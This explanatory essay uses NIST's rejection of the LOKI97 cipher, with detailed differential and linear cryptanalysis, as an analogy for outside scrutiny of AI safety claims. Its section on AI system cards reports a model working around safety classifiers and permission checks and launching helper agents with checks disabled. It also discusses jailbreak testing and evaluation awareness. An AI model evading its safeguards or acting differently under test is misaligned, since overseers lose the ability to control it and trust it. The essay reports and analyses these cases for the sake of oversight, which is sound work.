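# The rejection of the LOKI97 cipher and what it shows about testing AI safety claims before deployment

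## Ciphers, AI safety claims and how outsiders can test them

LOKI97 is a cipher, a method of scrambling data so that only someone with a secret key can read it. Lawrie Brown, Josef Pieprzyk and Jennifer Seberry submitted it from Australia to a public contest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran from 1997 to 2000 to choose a new encryption standard for the federal government. They published the full design and stated how strong they believed it to be. Two outside cryptographers used the design to show that the cipher was weaker than claimed, and NIST dropped it in the first round, before the government had used it to protect any data.

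Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems also publish safety claims about their products, often on the day of release and based largely on their own tests. The LOKI97 case is a small, well-documented example of outsiders checking a security claim before anyone relied on it. How far it applies to AI depends on details of both fields, starting with what a cipher's designers promise.

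### Block ciphers and what it takes to break one

A block cipher encrypts data in blocks of a fixed size. Every entry in the contest had to handle 128-bit blocks with keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. A block cipher is a function that takes a key K and a plaintext block P and returns a ciphertext block C = E_K(P). For any one key, the function must be a permutation, because if two plaintexts gave the same ciphertext, the receiver could not tell which one was sent. To someone without the key, an ideal block cipher would look like a permutation picked at random from all the possible ones. NIST judged entries partly on how close they came to that ideal.

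Designers approach the ideal by repeating a fairly simple scrambling step, called a round, many times, each time mixing in a round key computed from the main key. Extra rounds make the cipher slower and usually harder to attack. Two standard attacks follow a pattern through the rounds. Differential cryptanalysis tracks how a chosen difference between two inputs passes through the cipher, and linear cryptanalysis exploits slight statistical correlations between input, output and key bits. Each further round weakens the pattern, and Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (1999) point out in *Status Report on the First Round of the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* that enough rounds will defeat both attacks. Nobody can say in any absolute sense how many rounds are enough, because the estimate depends on how many rounds the best current attacks can get through, and attacks improve.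 The designers of Serpent, another entry, allowed for this by using twice as many rounds as they thought necessary.

Exhaustive search is an attack that works on any cipher. An attacker who holds a plaintext or two with the matching ciphertexts tries every possible key until one fits. For a key of n bits, this takes at most 2^n trials, and half that on average. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the 1977 cipher that the contest was meant to replace, has 56-bit keys. A machine testing a trillion keys a second would try all of them in about 20 hours, but would need about 10^19 years to try all the 128-bit keys. Roback and Dworkin (1999), in *First Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) Candidate Conference*, wrote that recent successful searches of this kind were ending the useful life of DES.

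Cryptographers compare every other attack with exhaustive search, and if a cipher is well designed, no attack takes less effort. That effort includes the computing steps, the memory and the number of messages the attacker needs. Known plaintexts are messages whose encryptions the attacker has seen, for instance because many files begin with the same standard header. Chosen plaintexts are messages the attacker has picked and had encrypted, which is usually harder to arrange. An attack that needs only known plaintexts is therefore more worrying than one that needs chosen plaintexts, other things being equal.

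Cryptographers call a cipher broken once someone describes an attack that takes less work than its designers claimed possible, even if nobody could carry it out. The attack on LOKI97 needed about 2^56 known or chosen plaintexts, all encrypted under one key. At 16 bytes a block, that is more than a billion gigabytes of text, far more than an eavesdropper in the 1990s could realistically have collected.

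There are decent reasons for this use of "broken", though it can look like pedantry to an outsider. The designers' claim is a number, and the attack shows that the number is wrong. If they missed this attack, they may have missed a faster one, and later researchers tend to improve on a first attack. NIST also wanted a standard that would last at least thirty years and had other candidates, so it had little cause to accept a cipher already shown to be weaker than its designers claimed. A broken cipher doesn't necessarily expose anybody's messages on the day the attack appears.

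All such analysis requires knowing how the cipher works. Cryptographers have long assumed that their opponents will know too. In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key becomes public. The reasons for this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, are mostly practical. The design is in every device and every copy of the software, many people handle it, and replacing it takes years, while the owner of a key can change the key in a moment. Keeping the design secret may well slow an attacker down, but it also prevents outsiders from finding flaws and reporting them.

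### The rules of the contest

NIST wrote that principle into the competition. In its formal call for entries, *Announcing Request for Candidate Algorithm Nominations for the Advanced Encryption Standard* (1997), NIST ruled out classified and proprietary submissions and said it would make the entries public. *Announcing Development of a Federal Information Processing Standard for Advanced Encryption Standard*, the notice that opened the process in January 1997, had asked for comments on draft criteria, and NIST received more than thirty sets.

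| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 January 1997 | NIST announces the process and asks for comments on draft criteria |
| 12 September 1997 | Formal call for entries |
| 15 June 1998 | Deadline; NIST has 21 submissions |
| 20 August 1998 | NIST accepts 15 and publishes them at a conference in Ventura, California; Round 1 begins |
| 22–23 March 1999 | Second conference, on the analyses so far |
| 15 April 1999 | Round 1 comments close |
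| August 1999 | NIST names five finalists: MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish |
| 15 May 2000 | Round 2 comments close |
| 2 October 2000 | NIST chooses Rijndael, by Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen of Belgium |

Each entrant had to hand over a package containing:

- a complete written specification, with every equation, table and parameter that a programmer would need (NIST also strongly encouraged entrants to explain their design choices);
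- the cipher's expected strength, stated as the work an attacker would face, for each size of key and block;
- an analysis of the cipher against known attacks, with any weak keys the designers knew of, or a statement that they knew of none;
- whatever mathematical argument they could offer that the cipher contained no trapdoor, meaning a hidden weakness that lets its maker in;
- source code, in a readable reference version and in versions tuned for speed;
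- test values, pairing inputs with correct outputs;
- estimates of speed, and an account of the cipher's advantages and limitations;
- signed statements about patents, and agreement to royalty-free use if the cipher won.

The package had to be in English, with the code and test values on 3.5-inch floppy disks.

The stated strength replaced a general assurance with a specific figure that others could disprove. NIST said it would take into account attacks showing that a cipher was less secure than its entrant had claimed. It would also consider whether claimed attacks were practical, so a theoretical attack would not automatically disqualify a cipher.

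NIST made only clerical checks before accepting a candidate. Staff checked that the legal documents were complete, that the package met all the requirements, and that the code reproduced the test values. Six of the 21 packages were incomplete. According to Roback and Dworkin, Miles Smid, who managed NIST's security technology group, told the Ventura conference that the agency had done no cryptanalysis and that acceptance was no indication of a candidate's strength. NIST did not plan to do any cryptanalysis later, either. It would measure speed, test the output for randomness, and otherwise read what the public sent in. It offered no prize money for attacks.

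Entrants also could not withdraw a cipher after the deadline or alter it during Round 1. Before Round 2, the remaining entrants could make small changes if they gave reasons, but they could not substantially redesign their ciphers. Reviewers could therefore spend months on a specification without worrying that its designers would change it in the meantime.

Distribution was less even because of US export controls. NIST gave away two CD-ROMs, one with the specifications and one that added the code. The controls covered only the disc with the code, so a reviewer in Europe could get the written design freely but needed a licence for the code. About 200 people came to Ventura. By the end of Round 1, a little under eight months later, NIST had received 28 papers for the second conference and 56 sets of public comments. The reviewers were volunteers who chose which ciphers to study, and Nechvatal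 and colleagues mention that some candidates received no comments on security analysis at all. A lack of comments could mean that people had tried and failed to break a cipher, or that nobody had tried very hard.

### What AI developers claim

A safety claim about an AI system is a developer's statement that the system lacks a dangerous ability, has effective safeguards, or will not act harmfully. Developers make most of these claims in system cards, long documents they publish alongside a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, contains all three kinds of claim. Fable and Mythos are versions of the same underlying model. Fable is for the general public and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic restricts it to people and organisations it has vetted.

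The claim that Mythos 5.1 lacks an ability concerns biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic defines a threshold, CB-2, which a model crosses if it can replace the scarce experts whose skills are now the main barrier to developing novel weapons of this kind, and it determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross it. Part of the evidence came from specialists who worked with the model and scored its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insight comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and another gave it 0. No specialist gave it a 4. Anthropic says it holds the judgment "with some uncertainty", which seems right because there were few scores and they varied widely.

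Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. A jailbreak is a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic counts one as critical only if it is easy to find, easy to turn into an attack and effective across many harmful tasks, on a model that adds a good deal to what attackers can already do. The cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. A probe on the model's internal activity screens all traffic, and what it flags goes to a second model, which helps decide whether to block the exchange. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker targets the guarded model with up to 400 calls and can back up and try again whenever it is blocked. Anthropic calls jailbreaking the safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible.

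The third kind of claim is about what the model will do of its own accord. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, roughly a model pursuing ends its developers did not intend, as "low". It raised the rating from "very low" in August 2026 after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The card also reports that internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very occasionally launching helper agents with those checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions monitored. The "low" rating is a judgment about all of this evidence together. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the card for the model's November successor, reports that Anthropic again found that CB-2 had not been crossed and that misalignment risk was low.

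These claims support each other. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that its models did not reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which is a claim of missing ability. It treated the same models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and relied on safeguards in those areas. GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level in cybersecurity, so OpenAI strengthened the protections around it. As models improve, claims of missing ability stop being true one by one, and the case for safety depends more on safeguards and behaviour.

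### Access, and claims that outsiders cannot check

A reviewer with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. An AI company's ordinary customers have this kind of access, as does someone holding a sealed encryption device. White-box access adds the internals, which are the specification for a cipher and, for an AI model, the weights (the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds) and the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. NIST's randomness tests needed only black-box access, but differential and linear attacks start from the structure of the cipher's rounds, so they require the specification, which everyone in the contest had.

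Reviewers of AI models often get partial access. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, had access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 26 October 2026, about three weeks before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) lists some variants with full production safeguards, one with the external biological classifiers off, and one with no biological safeguards. On a test of requests to evade screening, the production variants refused every request. An early variant without the classifiers rarely refused, which meant that the model's own training was contributing little. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. A tester with only the production version would have seen only refusals and had no reason to suspect that the model's training was a weak safeguard.

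A claim is unverifiable when outsiders cannot check it with the access and information they have, even if an evaluator under contract could. Of Anthropic's three claims, the one about jailbreaks is the easiest for outsiders to test. Anyone with an account can look for a jailbreak, and a single critical one would refute the claim. Failed attempts do not prove the claim, just as failed attacks do not prove that a cipher is secure.

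The CB-2 claim is harder to test. A serious test would require specialists, weeks of work and a version of the model that the public cannot use, and the parties would still have to agree on what result would meet the threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision on CB-2 but complains that the scores rise with each model and Anthropic has not made clear what higher score would have triggered the threshold.

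No single observation would settle a safety claim about misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August in redacted form, bases its case on eight numbered claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its threat modelling is sufficient. Outsiders can follow the reasoning and dispute a step, but some of the evidence comes from monitoring the model's use inside the company, and they cannot check those figures.

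The analogy between ciphers and AI systems needs testing against cases before anyone bases policy on it. In both fields a developer claims that determined opponents will fail, and one opponent who succeeds can show that the claim is wrong. But "low" risk from an AI system has no yardstick comparable to exhaustive key search for a cipher. A cipher's specification is also short, and Nechvatal and colleagues call one finalist, RC6, simple enough to memorise, whereas a person given a model's weights cannot read off from them what the model will do. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, has no counterpart in cryptography, because a cipher given the same key and block returns the same output whether or not anyone is testing it. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common in its models than it believes.

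## LOKI97: the design, the security claim and the attack

By 1998 Lawrie Brown, Josef Pieprzyk and Jennifer Seberry had been publishing block ciphers for eight years, and outside cryptographers had found faults in both of their earlier ones. They designed LOKI97 to correct those faults and to meet NIST's demand for longer blocks and keys. They addressed most of the earlier criticisms, but the attack on LOKI97 exploited new parts of the design.

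### LOKI89 and LOKI91

The three published their first cipher, LOKI, in 1990 as an alternative to DES, and later renamed it LOKI89. It encrypted 64-bit blocks under a 64-bit key in 16 rounds. In *Cryptanalysis of LOKI*, Lars Knudsen (1991) showed that every key had 15 equivalents that encrypted all messages identically. An attacker therefore had only 2^60 keys to try, a sixteenth of the number the designers had claimed. Knudsen also found that differential cryptanalysis worked, at least in principle, on versions with up to 14 rounds, but not on the full 16.

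Matthew Kwan joined the designers for a revised version, LOKI91, which Knudsen also analysed. *Introducing the new LOKI97 Block Cipher* (Brown and Pieprzyk, 1998) summarises what Knudsen and others found. No differential pattern was likely enough to support an attack, but with several billion chosen plaintexts an attacker could cut the work of exhaustive search by almost a factor of four. Knudsen also showed that the scrambling function in each round could produce only 8/13 of its 2^32 possible outputs, so different inputs must sometimes give the same output. Eli Biham found an attack that exploited relations between the round keys. Three other researchers tried linear cryptanalysis and concluded that versions with 12 or more rounds were immune to it. Brown and Pieprzyk thought LOKI91 reasonably secure, apart from a weak procedure for deriving its round keys and an effective key length of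 about 60 bits.

Knudsen's differential attack on LOKI89 stopped short of the full 16 rounds, and he found none that would work on LOKI91. The LOKI family's reputation was somewhat worse than these results justified. In December 1998 the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's Journal (1998) told its readers that LOKI97 had fallen to a differential attack, just as LOKI89 and LOKI91 had.

Brown did most of the work on LOKI97 during a 1997 sabbatical in Norway and at Wollongong in Australia. Pieprzyk designed the substitution tables, and he and Seberry criticised the rest. Knudsen's *Practically secure Feistel ciphers* had set out principles for designing ciphers of the LOKI type, and Brown and Pieprzyk took four conditions from it as their goals: no simple relations between keys and data, no key weaker than any other, resistance to differential attack, and resistance to linear attack.

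### How LOKI97 encrypts a block

LOKI97 is a Feistel cipher, like DES and the earlier LOKI ciphers. A Feistel cipher splits each block into a left half L and a right half R. In each round it feeds R and some key material into a function f, combines the output with L using XOR, and swaps the halves. XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. XORing with the same value twice restores the original, so a receiver who can recompute f can undo the round without inverting f. The cipher will therefore decrypt correctly even if the designer chooses an f that gives the same output for several inputs.

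In LOKI97 the block is 128 bits, so each half is 64 bits, and there are 16 rounds. Brown and Pieprzyk altered the usual scheme by adding key material to the right half both before and after f uses it. Each round has three 64-bit subkeys of its own. Calling them K1, K2 and K3, the round computes

new R = L XOR f(R + K1, K2)

new L = R + K1 + K3

The plus sign means addition modulo 2^64, which is ordinary addition except that any carry out of the top bit is dropped. Brown and Pieprzyk mixed addition with XOR because the two operations are algebraically incompatible. The carries in an addition usually change the XOR differences that an attacker is following.

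The function f takes a 64-bit input and the subkey K2, and works in five steps:

1. It cuts the input into two 32-bit words. For each position, one bit of K2 decides whether the two words exchange their bits there. Brown and Pieprzyk took this keyed swap from an earlier cipher of Kwan's called ICE.
2. It expands the 64 bits to 96 by using half of them twice, and arranges the result in eight overlapping groups of 13 or 11 bits.
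3. It looks up each group in a fixed table, called an S-box, which returns 8 bits. Groups of 13 bits go to a table called S1 and groups of 11 to a table called S2.
4. It rearranges the 64 bits that come out, so that the eight bits from any one S-box go to eight different S-boxes in the next step.
5. It applies a second layer of the same S-boxes. Each now takes 8 bits of data and fills its remaining 3 or 5 input positions with bits straight from K2.

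The S-boxes have to destroy any simple relation between input and output. Pieprzyk filled them by cubing numbers in a finite field, which is a finite set of numbers where adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing (except by zero) always gives another number in the set. In the fields he used, each number is a string of n bits, addition is XOR, and multiplication is multiplication of polynomials followed by taking a remainder. Squaring is linear in such a field, so it would leave a simple relation in place. Cubing is the lowest non-linear power, and it gives every number a different result when n is odd. The S-boxes therefore take inputs of 13 and 11 bits, although these are awkward sizes for a computer. S1 flips every bit of its input, cubes the result in a field of 2^13 numbers, and keeps the last 8 bits. S2 does the same in a field of 2^11 numbers.

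A field of eight numbers is small enough to write out. This table omits the initial bit flips and uses remainders after division by x³ + x + 1.

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Last two bits of the cube | 00 | 01 | 11 | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | 10 |

Cubing only reorders the eight numbers. The S-box then drops the top bit of each cube, so each output comes from two inputs. For example, 0 and 3 both give 00. In LOKI97, each output of S1 comes from 32 inputs, and each output of S2 comes from 8. The S-boxes therefore have no inverse, but a Feistel cipher doesn't need one.

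A second Feistel-type process generates the subkeys. It starts with the user's key, expanded to 256 bits if necessary, and runs for 48 rounds with the same function f, producing one subkey per round. The designers intended this key schedule to answer the criticism of LOKI91, and it seems to do so well. They looked for keys that would produce repetitive subkeys and found that one 256-bit key forces the first four subkeys to zero, but they could not force the first five. The attack that Vincent Rijmen and Knudsen published did not depend on any weakness in the key schedule.

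### The designers' claim and their reasons for it

Brown and Pieprzyk expected that breaking LOKI97 would require an exhaustive search of 2^128, 2^192 or 2^256 trials, depending on the length of the key. Each trial would take about as much work as four encryptions, because the attacker has to derive the subkeys before testing the key. They wrote that no faster attack was "currently known", so exhaustive search was the expected strength "at present". They called their analysis preliminary.

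The designers' case on differential cryptanalysis began with the S-boxes. Suppose two inputs to an S-box differ in a fixed pattern of bits. Pieprzyk proved that with cubing alone, any particular output difference occurs for either two inputs or none, which is the most even spread possible. Dropping the extra output bits merges some of these cases. The designers then counted how often two different inputs give identical outputs. With the worst input difference, this happens for 32 of the 8,192 inputs to S1 and 8 of the 2,048 inputs to S2, which is 1 in 256 for both.

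Identical outputs are especially useful to someone attacking a Feistel cipher. If a difference enters f and no difference comes out, nothing spreads to the other half of the block, so no difference enters f in the next round and the pattern passes through that round with certainty. The attacker therefore depends on a 1 in 256 chance only every second round, or eight times in 16 rounds, and the whole pattern holds with probability (2^-8)^8 = 2^-64. Brown and Pieprzyk did this calculation and presented 2^-64 as the best an attacker could do, though they did not expect anyone to come close. They argued that the additions of key material would normally destroy a fixed XOR difference, and that the keyed swap would destroy differences tracked under addition.

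This part of the argument was weak even before anyone attacked it. A pattern that holds once in 2^64 pairs gives an attack with very roughly 2^64 chosen plaintexts, far less than 2^128 trials. The best-case probability was therefore too high to support the claimed strength. The claim depended on the additions and the keyed swap making attacks much harder, and the designers argued for that verbally without giving a number.

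Brown and Pieprzyk did give a figure for linear cryptanalysis, and it appeared to rule the attack out. A linear approximation is an equation between a few input, output and key bits that holds slightly more or less than half the time. The difference from one half is called the bias, and the amount of data an attacker needs grows as the inverse square of the bias. Brown and Pieprzyk calculated that no approximation of S2 has a bias above 2^-6, and none of S1 above 2^-7. To cross both layers of f, an attacker must combine two approximations, and by a standard theorem of Mitsuru Matsui's the combined bias is at most 2 × 2^-6 × 2^-6 = 2^-11. The same theorem applied to 16 rounds gives 2^15 × (2^-11)^16 = 2^-161. An attacker would therefore need about 2^322 known plaintexts, but only 2^128 different blocks exist.

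The designers also tested the finished cipher by encrypting random blocks under random keys, flipping one input bit, and counting how many of the 128 output bits changed. Over 640,384 tests, the average was 63.996, and the ideal is 64. NIST ran its own randomness tests in the first round of the contest. According to *Second Advanced Encryption Standard Candidate Conference* (Dworkin, 1999), these found nothing statistically significant for any of the 15 candidates. Neither set of tests revealed the weaknesses that Rijmen and Knudsen found by studying LOKI97's structure.

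### The differential attack

Rijmen and Knudsen were outside the LOKI97 team but competed with it. Rijmen co-designed Rijndael, the eventual winner, and Knudsen worked on two other entries, Serpent and DEAL. Rijmen presented their work at NIST's second conference, in Rome, and the figures below come from an account of it by Morris Dworkin of NIST.

The attack starts from an exception to the rule that addition destroys XOR differences. If two numbers differ only in the top bit, adding the same number to both leaves them differing only in that bit. For example, in four-bit binary, 3 is 0011 and 11 is 1011. Adding 6 to 3 gives 9, or 1001. Adding 6 to 11 gives 17, which wraps round to 1, or 0001, because four bits can only hold numbers up to 15. The results still differ only in the top bit. This works for any added number because a change in the top bit can affect other bits only through a carry,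 and a carry out of the top bit is discarded.

A difference in a lower bit may not survive addition unchanged. The numbers 3 and 1 (0011 and 0001) differ in one bit, but adding 6 gives 9 and 7 (1001 and 0111), which differ in three. Brown and Pieprzyk had this ordinary case in mind, and noted in brackets that a difference might survive the addition in "a small fraction of cases". But a difference in the top bit always survives, whatever the key.

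Rijmen and Knudsen combined this with the fact that the S-boxes have no inverse. They considered two plaintext blocks that differ only in the top bit of the left half.

| Round | Difference entering f | Chance that the pattern continues | Difference after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | None | Certain | Top bit of the right half |
| Even | Top bit | 1 in 256 | Top bit of the left half |

After two rounds the difference returns to its starting value, so the same two steps can repeat. Cryptanalysts call this a two-round iterative characteristic. Fifteen rounds that begin and end with an odd round contain seven even ones, so the chance that a pair follows the pattern throughout is (2^-8)^7 = 2^-56. Dworkin reports this probability for the best 15-round characteristic. With an ideal 128-bit cipher, a particular output difference would occur about once in 2^128 pairs.

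The keyed swap in f does little to prevent this. It either leaves the top bit alone or exchanges it with the top bit of the lower 32-bit word. The expansion step sends each of those positions to only one S-box, S1 for one and S2 for the other. The designers had observed that the odds were the same for both S-boxes. They had also published a table showing what happens when a single input bit of an S-box flips. For most input positions, all eight output bits stayed the same in 1 case out of 256.

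A pattern over 15 rounds is enough to attack a 16-round cipher. In general, the attacker collects pairs of ciphertexts, guesses part of the key material for the remaining round, and checks which guess makes the predicted difference appear too often to be chance. Rijmen and Knudsen estimated that the attack would need 2^56 chosen plaintexts. LOKI97 has 16 rounds whatever the key length, so a 256-bit key gives no extra protection against this attack.

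2^56 is smaller than 2^128, the number of possible keys, by a factor of 2^72, or nearly 5 × 10^21. But 2^56 plaintext blocks are still an enormous amount of data, a little over 10^18 bytes, and the attacker also needs the matching ciphertexts. Brown and Pieprzyk timed LOKI97 at 1.37 seconds per megabyte on a 233 MHz Pentium II. At that speed, one computer would take almost 48,000 years to encrypt this data, and a thousand computers using the same key would take 48 years.

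Encrypting 2^56 chosen blocks to attack LOKI97 is less practical than searching all 2^56 DES keys, which people were doing by 1998. Someone searching for a DES key runs the trials on their own machines, as fast as their budget allows, but the LOKI97 attacker has to get the victim's equipment to encrypt all the chosen blocks under a single key.

### The linear attack

The linear attack starts at the other end of the word, with the lowest bit. That bit of a sum receives no carry, so it is always the XOR of the lowest bits of the two numbers added. LOKI97's additions are therefore perfectly linear in that bit and do not hinder an attacker.

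The rest of the attack depends on how the second layer of S-boxes uses the key. The round key alone determines part of each S-box's input, so the output bits may not be balanced, according to a slide headed *Security of Loki97* on Princeton University's website. The small table of cubes above has the same fault. Over all eight inputs, the left-hand bit of the two-bit output is 1 exactly half the time. But if a key bit fills the top position of the input and that bit is 0, only inputs 0 to 3 can occur, and the left-hand bit is 1 for just one of the four. If the key bit is 1, only inputs 4 to 7 can occur, and the left-hand bit is 1 for three of the four.

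A user's key stays the same for many messages, so an imbalance of this kind lasts as long as the key does. An attacker can use it without following anything through the first layer of S-boxes. The designers' bound was probably so inaccurate because their calculation treated the key bits entering the second layer like any other inputs and assumed that an attacker would have to approximate both layers.

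Rijmen and Knudsen's two best approximations over 15 rounds had strengths of 2^-22 and 2^-29. Dworkin calls these figures probabilities, but they are presumably differences from a probability of one half, the usual measure. The designers' formula gives 2^-151 for the same number of rounds. The stronger approximation holds for only 1 in 16,384 keys (2^-14), and the weaker for only 1 in 128 (2^-7). The data needed grows with the inverse square of the strength, so the weaker approximation needs about 16,000 times as much data as the stronger.

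The linear attack is more worrying than the differential attack in that it needs only known plaintexts. But by these figures its best approximations apply to fewer than 1 key in 100, and Dworkin mentions no such limit on the differential attack. Nechvatal and colleagues report that NIST verified the attacks. Wenling Wu, Bao Li, Denguo Feng and Sihan Qing continued the work with a 1999 paper on several of the candidates and an article on the linear cryptanalysis of LOKI97 in February 2000, after NIST had dropped the cipher.

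### How quickly the attack came, and the proposed repair

Brown and Pieprzyk's paper is dated 12 June 1998. Roback and Dworkin cite Rijmen and Knudsen's note, *Weaknesses in LOKI97*, with the date 15 June 1998, three days later.

The dates don't establish that. NIST did not release the entries until 20 August, so Rijmen and Knudsen must have worked from a copy that the designers had released themselves. The paper of 12 June directs readers to a website for its "latest version", and Brown had been working on the design since 1997. Neither the paper nor the conference reports say when the design first became public, so Rijmen and Knudsen may have had it for three days or for some months. The safer claim is that their note was dated the day entries closed, 66 days before NIST opened its public review. Later accounts can make the attack look slower than it was. The Princeton slide dates it to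 January 1999, which probably refers to the version written for the Rome conference.

Seberry presented LOKI97 at the first conference, in Ventura, on 21 August, and raised the attack herself. The slides for the talk, *LOKI97* (Brown, Pieprzyk and Seberry, 1998), credited Rijmen and Knudsen with both the differential and the linear attack and suggested a change to counter each.

Brown and colleagues proposed to counter the differential attack by shifting the expansion step down by two bits, so that the top bit would be among those it uses twice. A difference in that bit would then enter two S-boxes at once, and both would have to give unchanged outputs for the pattern to continue, which ought to be much less likely than 1 in 256. They wrote that the change "should thwart" the attack. They had no specific fix for the linear attack and intended only to consider other ways of feeding the key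 into the second layer to remove the bias.

Dianelos Georgoudis, who presented the rival cipher FROG on the same day, appreciated Seberry's candour. In *Live from the First AES Conference*, which he posted online as dian...@tecapro.com (1998), he reported that she had explained the attack plainly and had said it was easy to correct.

She may have been right about the differential attack. But a small change that blocks one known pattern is not much evidence about patterns nobody has looked for yet, and a new way of keying the second layer would have needed a fresh analysis. Georgoudis met the same difficulty in Rome seven months later, when David Wagner presented an attack on a class of weak keys in FROG. When Georgoudis questioned him, Wagner replied that there was probably a quick fix for that class, but that he would not be confident there were no others.

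The contest rules did not let entrants alter a cipher during the first round, so the reviewers kept judging LOKI97 as submitted. Rijmen formally presented the attack in Rome on 23 March 1999. Later that day the submitters answered criticism and questions as a panel. Dworkin records that LOKI97 was one of only two ciphers, out of 15, with nobody there to represent them.

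## How NIST judged LOKI97 and the other fourteen candidates

After Round 1 closed in April 1999, a team of NIST staff met several times over two months to choose the finalists. They considered scoring the candidates numerically but decided they couldn't, because some had received no security analysis and outsiders had reported that others were broken. They made a first cut on security, then weighed speed, memory use, flexibility and simplicity. Nechvatal and colleagues list five candidates with major attacks against them: LOKI97, DEAL, FROG, HPC and MAGENTA. None became a finalist.

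### The verdict on LOKI97

NIST gave four reasons for dropping LOKI97. Linear and differential attacks using relatively few known and chosen plaintexts had raised "serious questions" about its security. The cipher was also slow and needed too much permanent memory for smart cards, and nobody had identified a significant advantage to offset these faults. Accounts like the one in Dr. Dobb's Journal, which attribute the rejection to a differential attack, omit the linear attack and the other three reasons.

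On a Pentium Pro running C code, LOKI97 took about 2,150 clock cycles to encrypt a block, compared with 440 for Rijndael and 260 for RC6. NIST considered 2,000 bytes of permanent storage reasonable for a low-end smart card and quoted an estimate of 8,000 for LOKI97, whose S-boxes are big tables. However, Dworkin records that LOKI97 came fourth in NIST's own speed tests of the Java versions, so the verdict of "poor performance across the platforms" was slightly too strong. The RC6 and E2 teams disputed those Java timings, though.

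It's hard to say how much each reason counted, because the five attacked ciphers were also among the slowest, which NIST called a coincidence. NIST advanced Serpent, which was slow, and MARS, which needed a lot of memory, so neither fault was enough to eliminate a cipher with no known attack. No fast cipher suffered a major attack, so NIST never had to decide whether speed could make up for one. Speed probably could not have, because the team eliminated candidates on security first.

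Securing LOKI97 with extra rounds would have made a slow cipher much slower. Eli Biham, one of Serpent's designers, estimated how many rounds each candidate needed to withstand known attacks, and added a margin of two. His figure for LOKI97 was 38 rounds, but it had only 16, the largest shortfall of any cipher he rated. NIST complained that his method mixed guesses with hard information. But if he was even roughly right, a secure LOKI97 would have run at less than half the speed of the submitted version, which already took about five times as long as Rijndael.

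### Why repairs counted against a candidate

NIST had allowed small changes before Round 2 mainly in case every candidate had a security problem. That did not happen, and NIST then treated a proposed security fix as an admission that the cipher needed improving. It preferred candidates that needed no fix, and it worried that one exposed weakness might be a sign of others.

The main evidence for a cipher's security is that skilled people have attacked that exact design and failed, and changing the design makes some of that evidence irrelevant. NIST told the Rome conference that it would refuse changes that invalidated most of the Round 1 analysis. This looks hard on designers who admit a fault and correct it quickly, but NIST had several unbroken candidates, so it had little reason to accept a repaired cipher and start the analysis again. Doing so would have made sense if there had been only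 one candidate.

Four teams submitted modifications after Round 1, but the LOKI97 team did not. NIST accepted a change to how MARS computes its subkeys, because it was limited in scope and meant to save memory. It rejected a change to CRYPTON that altered both the key schedule and the S-boxes. It did not rule on fixes for HPC and SAFER+, because neither cipher would have reached Round 2 even if its fix had worked.

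### MAGENTA, FROG, HPC and DEAL

Deutsche Telekom's MAGENTA was the only candidate whose design attendees at the Ventura conference had been unable to see in advance. Michael Jacobson presented it on 20 August 1998. *Cryptanalysis of Magenta* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998), dated the same day, described an attack on it. Georgoudis reported online that audience members began suggesting attacks during the questions. He found this "rather shameful", because NIST had just announced months of review.

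With a 128-bit key, MAGENTA is a six-round Feistel cipher. It cuts the key into two 64-bit halves, K1 and K2, and uses K1 in rounds 1, 2, 5 and 6 and K2 in rounds 3 and 4. The attack goes as follows:

1. Guess K1, and use the guess to encrypt a plaintext through the first two rounds.
2. Choose a second intermediate value that has the same half entering round 3, and work backwards to the plaintext that would produce it.
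3. Obtain the ciphertexts of both plaintexts and use the guess to undo the last two rounds.
4. Compute the output of the round function in round 3 for each. The inputs and K2 were the same, so the outputs must match. If they don't, the guess was wrong.

The attacker has to try 2^64 guesses instead of 2^128 keys, but needs about 2^64 chosen plaintexts, which is even less practical than the 2^56 needed for LOKI97. A variant needs only 2^33 known plaintexts, or about 137 gigabytes, but takes 2^97 steps.

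The fault was in the order of the subkeys, and it existed whatever the round function did. Jacobson had analysed that function in some detail and argued that no practical differential or linear attack existed, which may well have been true. Klaus Huber of Deutsche Telekom told the Rome conference that a new key schedule would easily remove the weakness and that he was still choosing one.

FROG came from Georgoudis's company in Costa Rica. Most ciphers have fixed steps, and the key only supplies some of the numbers. In FROG, a large internal key derived from the user's key also determines the steps, such as which other byte of the block to alter next. According to Roback and Dworkin, Georgoudis argued that an attacker who lacks the key does not know the process, so FROG is difficult to model mathematically and standard attacks should fail. He added that if FROG resisted those attacks without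 being designed to, people could be more confident about attacks not yet invented. He admitted in his conference report that he had done no cryptanalysis of it.

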